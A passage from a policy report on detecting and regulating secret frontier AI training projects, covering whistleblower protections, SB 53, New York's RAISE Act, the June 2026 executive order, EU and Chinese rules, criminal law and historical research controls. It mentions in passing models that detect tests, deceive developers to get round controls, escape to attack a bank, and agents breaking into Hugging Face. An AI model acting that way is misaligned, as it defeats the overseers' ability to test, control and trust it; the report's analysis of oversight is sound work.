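more than three times as high. If each method missed 10 per cent of the easy projects and 90 per cent of the difficult ones, the combined figure would be 33 per cent. If all four always failed on the same projects, it would be 50 per cent, and the second, third and fourth methods would add nothing.

In the 21 per cent case, more than 99 per cent of the projects that escape detection are hard to find. Detecting ordinary data centres or careless smugglers is therefore weak evidence that the projects that matter most would be found.

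*How to Catch a GPU* treats satellite pictures and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. That is fair for a particular building, but across many projects both signals weaken as the site gets smaller, so they will tend to miss the same projects. Chip records miss a different group, the projects whose hardware never appears in the accounts. Adding a method that fails for a different reason helps more than improving an existing one. The best candidate is an insider, who can know what the project is doing even if the building is small and the invoices are false.

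### Insiders and the law

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, partly because they can check many kinds of claim. An employee may know about a hidden site, a purchase under a false name or a dangerous test result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective of its eight ways to deal with covert projects.

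An employee's decision to report a hidden project may depend on whether the law will protect them. In the United States, whistleblower protections have developed one statute at a time, and most cover people who report violations of particular laws. An engineer who reports something dangerous but legal may not be protected. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect AI workers who report serious dangers as well as violations.

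California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone at a small secret project would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking.

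The documents that would prove an employee's claim usually belong to the employer. A 2016 US federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not cover disclosure to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, can also protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when there is an imminent danger to the public.

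Companies can discourage reports without breaking any of these rules. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. Even a well-protected whistleblower usually gets only the right to sue after losing a job, and other employers in a small industry may be wary of hiring them.

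People inside a classified government project have fewer options. They can go to an inspector general or, through the proper procedure, to the intelligence committees in Congress, but giving secrets to a journalist may be a crime. If the project is a waived special access program, few members of Congress may know enough to ask the right questions. An order from above can bring out more information. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all staff to report activities outside the agency's legal charter, and the replies ran to nearly 700 pages. But leaders who want the secret project are unlikely to give such an order.

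### Paying for information

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* takes as its model the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in a successful case, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants can stay anonymous. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the programme's own protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

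The SEC's whistleblower programme might already cover some secret AI projects. If a listed company misled investors about a dangerous model, an employee could report it as a possible securities offence. A $500 million penalty would bring a reward of $50 million to $150 million, enough to compensate for a lost career.

A reward that depends on a penalty would work poorly for the most worrying projects, because a government does not fine its own secret programme and a small group has no money to collect. It may also pay nothing to somebody who reports early enough to prevent an offence. A reward meant to expose secret AI projects would have to come from public funds and depend on the value of the warning. For whistleblowers abroad, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests guaranteed asylum for them and their families, which may matter more to them than money.

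### Why people may disbelieve a true warning

False warnings make it reasonable to doubt a true one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI developers are hiding a dangerous capability, and that an insider reports it at half of them, which produces 10 true warnings. Suppose also that at 5 per cent of the other 980, someone makes the same accusation by mistake or out of spite, which produces 49 false warnings. An official who receives one of these 59 warnings should think it about 17 per cent likely to be true, even though most insiders in this example are honest and well informed.

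If a second warning comes from someone with separate knowledge, and the same rates apply, the probability rises to about 67 per cent. If the second person only heard the story from the first, the probability should hardly change.

Governments have learned to be wary of insiders' claims. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States presented his story to the UN Security Council. An official who remembers that case will want proof, and an AI insider may have little to give. People on a compartmented project know only their own part of it. They can describe what a model did, but a transcript is easy to fake, and they cannot lawfully or safely take the model with them. The company can say that the employee misunderstood a test or resents a missed promotion, and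 some listeners will dismiss the warning as hype.

Warnings are most persuasive when they contain something outsiders can check. If an insider names a site, satellite pictures and power records become far more useful, because analysts no longer have to search a whole country. If the insider names a supplier, investigators can compare its deliveries with the chips on the premises. But investigators cannot photograph or count a hidden capability. Someone with the authority to demand access would have to test the model, and might still get the wrong answer if the model detected the test.

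## Who may lawfully develop a dangerous model

An official who believes a warning about a secret AI project usually can't act unless the project has broken a law, and often it hasn't. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China have written most of their AI rules for developers that release a model or sell a service. None of the three requires a licence to train a model. A developer that builds a dangerous model and never releases it can therefore stay within the law, at least until it lies about the model or somebody uses the model to commit a crime.

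### The federal order of June 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, as Keith noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2, a DNA model trained with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been well over the lower limit. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

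Trump signed his own order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The administration had changed its view because of models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process that begins with a classified benchmark, meaning secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted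 partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that the section creating this process does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Secret tests are harder to game, but a developer can find out whether its model qualifies only by revealing the model to the government. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long avoided this problem. Officials published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, and classified only their assessment methods. They could do the same for AI with a public threshold for computing power or capability.

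Officials finished the detailed framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House doesn't plan to publish it, Semafor reports, so what outsiders know comes from leaks. Politico's sources said the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites Axios' sources, who said the framework exempts open-source models and limits how a company's employees can use a new model during the 30 days. If they are right, that limit may be the only federal restraint on internal use, and it applies only to a company that has volunteered.

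The review may be less voluntary than the order suggests. An early draft would have made it mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one gave the government 90 days. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. An export order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days gave them reason to think so.

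Officials can apply that kind of pressure only to companies they know about, and they can't delay a launch if none is planned. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition, even if its developer voluntarily submitted it.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, does not forbid anyone from building a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the full text. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At the rental prices in the earlier worked example, a run of that size costs about $160 million to $240 million.

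The heavier duties and all the fines apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
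| Publish a report when releasing a model | Basic facts only | Yes, with a summary of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for breaking these rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The summaries on internal use are the only regular reports about unreleased models that any US law now in force requires. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict who sees them, and the public has no right to request them. A developer must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so one that made no assessment could argue it had nothing to send. It would probably still be breaking the law, because its published framework has to describe how it assesses that risk.

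Developers do not have to report a dangerous test result as an incident. To count as a critical safety incident, an event must generally have caused harm already. If a company's staff discover that its new model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the company does not have to report the discovery within 15 days. The exception to the harm requirement is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

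The threshold also covers less each year as training becomes more efficient. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, a developer can do so below California's threshold after

log 5 / log 3 ≈ 1.5 years,

or around the end of 2026. At a 16-fold annual fall it takes seven months. The legislature foresaw something like this. It wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law. From January 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

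New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate uses California's definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

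One clause in RAISE comes closer to a licence than anything in California's law. It bars large frontier developers from developing a frontier model in New York, even in part, until they file a statement giving their name, addresses, main owners and contacts. This is only registration, because the clause gives officials no power to refuse a filing on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), or $365,000 for a whole year.

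Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and other material reasonably necessary for the audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could expose a known company's false account of its internal models. But the audits do not begin until 2028, and a company that hides its existence won't hire an auditor. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California has since set up a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors.

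Texas has a rare law against building certain AI systems. It bars developers from making AI that encourages people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The ban applies only if the developer intends that result, so it does not cover a general model that happens to be good at hacking.

### Attempts to override the state laws

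The Trump administration would like to use pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law, against state rules on AI development. In March 2026 it told Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have not succeeded so far. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main attempts: an executive order that set up a task force to sue states, the March proposal to Congress, and a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute, and a president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so SB 53 remains in force.

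The bill most likely to change this is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its original text would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Saxena (2026) adds in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a related draft would suspend, for three years, state laws on how developers build models.

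Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stronger state laws would survive. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That would bring the most worrying use of an internal model under federal law for the first time. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

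### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold and much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $16 million to $24 million at the same rental prices. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model trained with less compute in this category if its capabilities justify it, which California's regulators can't do.

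A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, they may have to do this before training ends. They must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

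These duties apply to a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and models whose sole purpose is scientific research. A company in Paris that trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP should notify the Commission early if it intends to sell the model in Europe. If it intends to keep the model to itself, it can argue that it has no duty to notify, and an investigator would have to prove what the company planned.

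It is unclear whether the Act covers models used only internally. Its preamble exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products might well be essential to them. But the preamble only guides interpretation and is not itself binding, and courts have not yet ruled on the question.

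### China

Chinese regulators have focused on AI services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The rules expressly exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. On paper, a Chinese company that uses a powerful model only internally therefore has about as much freedom as a Californian company with little revenue.

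That may change. There is no law yet, but Chinese officials have called for faster AI legislation and for safety standards that cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, which presumably includes training.

In practice, Chinese companies also have to consider what officials want, even when no rule requires it. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The lack of a reporting rule would do little to protect a Chinese developer that hid a dangerous model from the government. But if the government approved of the project, nobody else in China could do much to stop it.

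### When building a model could be a crime

Prosecutors can also use general criminal law, which applies regardless of how much compute the developer used. Most of the relevant crimes require proof of the developer's intent, and knowing that a stranger might misuse the model isn't enough.

Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so. Model weights are not an agent, toxin or delivery system, so to convict a developer who had not yet worked with a pathogen, prosecutors would have to show that training the model was part of an attempt or a conspiracy to make a weapon. An attempt requires the intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, while a conspiracy requires an agreement.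 Section 842(p) separately prohibits distributing information about making weapons of mass destruction if the person intends it to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it in one. It does not cover training a model in private, because that does not involve distributing information.

The main US computer crime law, section 1030, punishes people for intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or intentionally damaging one, but not for making a tool that could do either. A company can legally build a copy of a bank's network and train a model to break into it. If the model escapes and attacks a real bank, prosecutors still have to find a person who intended the intrusion. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California brought a civil suit, which does not require proof of a crime.

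European law makes it easier than US federal law does to prosecute someone for making a hacking tool. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise producing a program designed mainly for breaking into computers, if the maker intends someone to use it for that. Britain has a similar offence, punishable by up to two years in prison. A gang in London that trains a hacking model to sell to criminals therefore commits an offence as soon as it makes the model, whereas US federal prosecutors would need to prove an attempt or a conspiracy. The intent requirement protects security researchers, who build much the same tools, but also a reckless company that never wanted anyone to use its model for crime.

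Export law applies only when something crosses a border or when a foreign person inside the United States receives controlled technology, which lawyers call a deemed export. Someone who violates it wilfully, which generally means knowing the conduct was unlawful, can face up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines require no intent. But the government must already have put a control on the item. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but four months later it said it would not enforce the rule.

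Fraud law is probably more useful, because a secret project has to tell investors and suppliers something. Wire fraud, under section 1343, means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through a lie that matters to the other side's decision. It requires intent to defraud and carries up to 20 years in prison. Founders who raise $700 million for a weather-forecasting company and spend it on a hacking model face a serious risk of prosecution. A developer that lies to a cloud company about its purpose may also be at risk. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove that a defendant meant to cause the victim a financial loss. But secrecy alone is not fraud, and investors who know the plan have not been deceived.

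Under section 1001, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a material false statement to the federal government can be imprisoned for up to five years. Hiding a fact is a crime under that section only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it, so a developer with no duty to report can say nothing. This is a strong argument for a federal reporting duty, even one with small fines. A developer could then no longer lawfully keep quiet about a model, and its executives could go to prison for a false report.

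The June order did not change any of this. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and its wording does not cover people who build the AI.

### A secret training run in California

Suppose a company nobody has heard of trains a general-purpose model in California with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the earlier worked example. It has no customers or revenue. A few rich investors know the plan and pay for the chips, which cost $510 million to $730 million. By December 2026, training is over and the staff have found that the model is very good at attacking the control systems of power grids, but the company releases nothing.

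Under federal law, the developer has not broken any rule on AI, because none applies. It needed no licence and had no duty to tell anyone about the training run. It could have offered the model to the NSA's testers, but did not have to.

SB 53 does cover the company, which became a frontier developer on the day it began training because the run is three times the threshold. But it has no revenue, so it isn't a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to give the state a safety framework or summaries of risk from internal use, and it doesn't have to publish a report until it releases a model. It must tell any employees who handle the risk of safety incidents about their right to report dangers. The discovery about power grids isn't an incident because nothing has gone wrong yet. So the company has probably complied with California's law.

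Suppose the model then deceives its developers in a way that does count as an incident, and the company doesn't report it within 15 days. The company has broken SB 53, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. The state attorney general might sue under California's unfair competition law, which can bring a court order and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for breaking another statute. Nobody has tested this approach against an AI developer that sells nothing.

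The New York and Illinois laws do not apply, since the company works only in California and neither law is yet in force. The EU's AI Act does not apply either, because the company has put nothing on the European market. Texas law would matter only if the company had connections there and intended its model to encourage crime. The general crimes do not cover its conduct, since it has attacked nobody, exported nothing, told its investors the truth and said nothing to the government. If it has committed an offence, the most likely one is unrelated to AI, such as running generators without an air-quality permit.

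If the company belongs to an investment firm with $600 million in annual revenue, the firm's revenue counts too. The company is then a large frontier developer and should have published a framework and sent the state regular summaries. If it ignores both duties for a year, a court might find five violations, one for the missing framework and four for the missing summaries. The maximum fine would be $5 million, or at most 1 per cent of the cost of the chips, so the company could treat it as a minor expense.

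SB 53 has a revenue test because the legislature wanted to exempt small companies. That is reasonable for a start-up with ten employees and a modest model, but less reasonable for a company that can spend half a billion dollars on one training run. A test based on training spending would still exempt the start-up and would cover the second company before it had sold anything.

### When a government builds the model

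Government projects are exempt from nearly all of these laws. RAISE defines a "person" as a non-governmental body. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Even without those clauses, the US Constitution would prevent a state from regulating the federal government's own work. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, including private contractors. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defence.

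The computer crime law has an exception for lawfully authorised intelligence and police work. A government agency may therefore build a hacking model and, within its authority, use it. Treaties on particular weapons set most of the limits on what it may build. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention would forbid a state from making a pathogen that its model designed, but it does not mention the model itself.

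Congress still oversees American military and intelligence projects. The Department of Defense must give it 30 days' notice of a special access program, and the president must by law keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of covert action, meaning secret attempts to influence events abroad, to eight congressional leaders.

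None of these notice rules carries a criminal penalty. Congress can refuse to fund a project, and officials who knowingly spend money it has not approved can face up to two years in prison under the Antideficiency Act. Nobody appears to have ever been prosecuted for this, however. Members who learn of a classified programme can't discuss it in public or with most of their colleagues, so they may find it hard to assemble a majority against it.

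Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can investigate classified programmes and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department, but they can't order a programme to stop. The defense secretary can block an investigation by the department's inspector general to protect national security, but must then explain the decision to Congress. Inspectors general also have limited independence. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them.

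Officials who break the law, for instance by lying to Congress, could in theory be prosecuted, but federal prosecutors work for the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising their core constitutional powers, and at least a presumption of immunity for their other official acts. Their subordinates don't have this immunity, but the president can pardon them. State prosecutors usually can't charge federal officers for carrying out duties that federal law authorises, and foreign courts generally recognise a similar immunity for official acts.

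The Iran-Contra affair shows how such a case might go. In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua and hid this from Congress. A court-appointed independent counsel charged 14 people, mostly with offences such as lying and obstruction, and obtained 11 convictions. Appeal courts overturned two of them, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people in 1992. The law that provided for independent counsels expired in 1999, so a comparable investigation today would depend on the Justice Department.

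China's military, courts and prosecutors all answer to the Communist Party. If the party's leadership approved a secret project, no Chinese institution could prosecute anyone for it.

### Actors and jurisdictions

The table shows the legal position in December 2026 for an actor that plans no other crime. It assumes the small group is adapting an open-weight model.

| Actor | US federal law | California | European Union | China |
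|---|---|---|---|---|
| State or military | Lawful with authority and funds; Congress must have notice | No power over federal projects | Outside the AI Act if purely military or for national security | Lawful with the leadership's approval |
| Leading AI company | Lawful; review is voluntary | Lawful; must publish a framework and report on internal use | Lawful; must notify the Commission if it will place the model on the EU market | Lawful; assessment and filing for many public services |
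| Unknown, well-funded company | Lawful; no duty to report | Lawful; must report incidents, but faces no SB 53 fine if its revenue is low | Lawful; no duties if the model stays off the EU market | Lawful without a public service, but officials may intervene |
| Small group | Lawful | Lawful; below the SB 53 threshold | Lawful; usually too little compute for the systemic-risk duties | Lawful without a public service, but officials may intervene |

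## How governments have controlled research done outside government

Since 1945 the United States has tried to control nuclear, cryptographic and biological research outside government, including lawful work that alarmed officials. Most of its legal tools restrict what researchers may tell others, and few restrict the research itself. They are therefore poorly suited to controlling a secret AI project, whose developers don't want to publish anything.

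### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb article

Officials normally have to decide to classify information, and they can do so only if the government produced it or controls it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, some information is secret without any such decision. All data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless officials have removed it from the category. The same applies to data on making the nuclear material for these weapons and on using that material to produce energy. A student who works out a bomb design at home could therefore go to prison for up to ten years if she shares it with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help a foreign country.

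Secrecy can also begin after research has started. Under Energy Department procedures, research on most new ways of separating uranium isotopes is open until a method shows reasonable potential to produce useful quantities. A capability threshold for AI would work in much the same way.

In 1979 the government used the Act against a magazine, *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate science courses, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing staff, with official permission. His editors sent a draft to the Energy Department, which asked a court to stop publication. US courts presume that such an order, called a prior restraint because it bans speech before it reaches its audience, violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused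 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin nevertheless barred publication of the technical parts of the article. Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement with Morland's help, but he thought the article could let a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and get the weapon sooner. He answered the objection that other countries would succeed eventually by saying that "time itself may be very important". He also reasoned that if he wrongly restricted the press, somebody could correct the error later, whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse.

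The case itself then led to more disclosures. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing what he had deduced from public sources and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed his letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case. The ban had lasted about six months. Morland's article appeared in November, and the Justice Department later said it would not prosecute anyone.

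No higher court has ruled on whether information can be secret from birth. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how AI rules would fare in American courts, points out that prosecutors often use the Espionage Act, rather than the Atomic Energy Act, to charge people who leak nuclear secrets. Any trial over nuclear secrets also risks revealing more of them.

Hydrogen bombs hardly spread after the design became public. Five countries had them in 1979. Since then, North Korea has said it tested one, and India has made a similar claim that many experts doubt. The most likely reason for the limited spread is that a country also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments license, guard and inspect.

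### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office screens applications against a classified list of sensitive subjects. The 1971 list, the latest outsiders have been able to read, included inflatable boats and solar generators. The office sends any application it flags to a defence agency. If the agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and may not describe the invention to anyone who doesn't already know about it. Someone who deliberately breaks the order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can lose the right to a patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

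*Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's collection of patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a recorded talk about the system, gives 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Most orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders (about 11 per cent) in the five years to 2024, and another 18 in 2025.

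In the spring of 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners had designed in Seattle. Davida's university protested, and both inventors went to the press. The government withdrew Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's later that year.

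Few inventors have challenged an order in court. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, argues that the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints, but that inventors struggle to get a judge to consider the question. Nestor adds that since 2013 patent law has given inventors more freedom to publish before they file, so an order may arrive after the invention is already public. The orders are also of limited use for AI because a developer who wants to keep a training method secret does not apply for a patent on it.

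### The fight over cryptography

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their work on public-key cryptography in 1976, unaware that Britain's GCHQ had already invented it. The NSA considered the technique classified, although Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material to invent it. In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that the society and its authors might be breaking the laws on arms exports, atomic secrets and classified information. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but reporters from *Science* found out.

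According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the university's lawyer concluded that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the rules on classified documents covered unclassified work on codes. The lawyer thought a prosecutor might call a public lecture an arms export, but that the charge might not survive a First Amendment challenge. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend him but couldn't go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October so that the students would not bear the risk, and nobody prosecuted him.

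The NSA's new director, Bobby Ray Inman, first sought a law for cryptography modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no chance in Congress. He then set up a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the agency before publication. The system lasted about a decade and collapsed as businesses found more uses for encryption.

The agency had more success with money and technical standards. It reviewed grant applications, though it missed the importance of one from Ron Rivest, who used the money to help develop the RSA cipher. It also pressed IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks later used widely. The agency wanted 48 bits instead of 64, and they settled on 56. Each lost bit halves the number of possible keys, so losing eight left an attacker with 1/256 as many to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group,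 built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

Export law was the government's strongest remaining means of control, because it treated encryption software as a munition. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported arms without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not restrict printed books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version back into a computer.

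Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules after the State Department refused to let him publish his encryption program, Snuffle, or the paper that explained it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him. The judges held that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). They did not extend this to object code, the string of ones and zeros that a machine runs.

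The appeals court opinion in *Bernstein*, famous for establishing that code is speech, has no legal force because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, before those judges ruled. Other courts have since agreed that the First Amendment covers source code, but they have not always protected the people who publish it. In 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

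### The influenza papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In December an advisory board to the US government recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

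The board could not compel the journals, but the journals delayed publication and the researchers agreed to pause their experiments. Nobody found a workable way to give the full papers only to the health officials who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions, which made clear that the altered viruses were less deadly than many had feared, and recommended publishing both. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

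The Dutch government did have legal power. It told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules, which carry criminal penalties. He applied for a licence under protest and received it in April 2012. His employer then went to court to establish that he had never needed one. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public, but in 2013 a court in Haarlem found that neither exemption applied, because the work had a practical aim and combined known methods in a new way. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so it is still unsettled whether he needed the licence.

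Governments had firmer control over the material and the money. American laboratories need federal approval to hold dangerous strains of the virus. From 2014 to 2017 the US government also stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. The pause constrained university scientists, who depend on grants, but a similar one would have little effect on an AI company that raises billions from investors.

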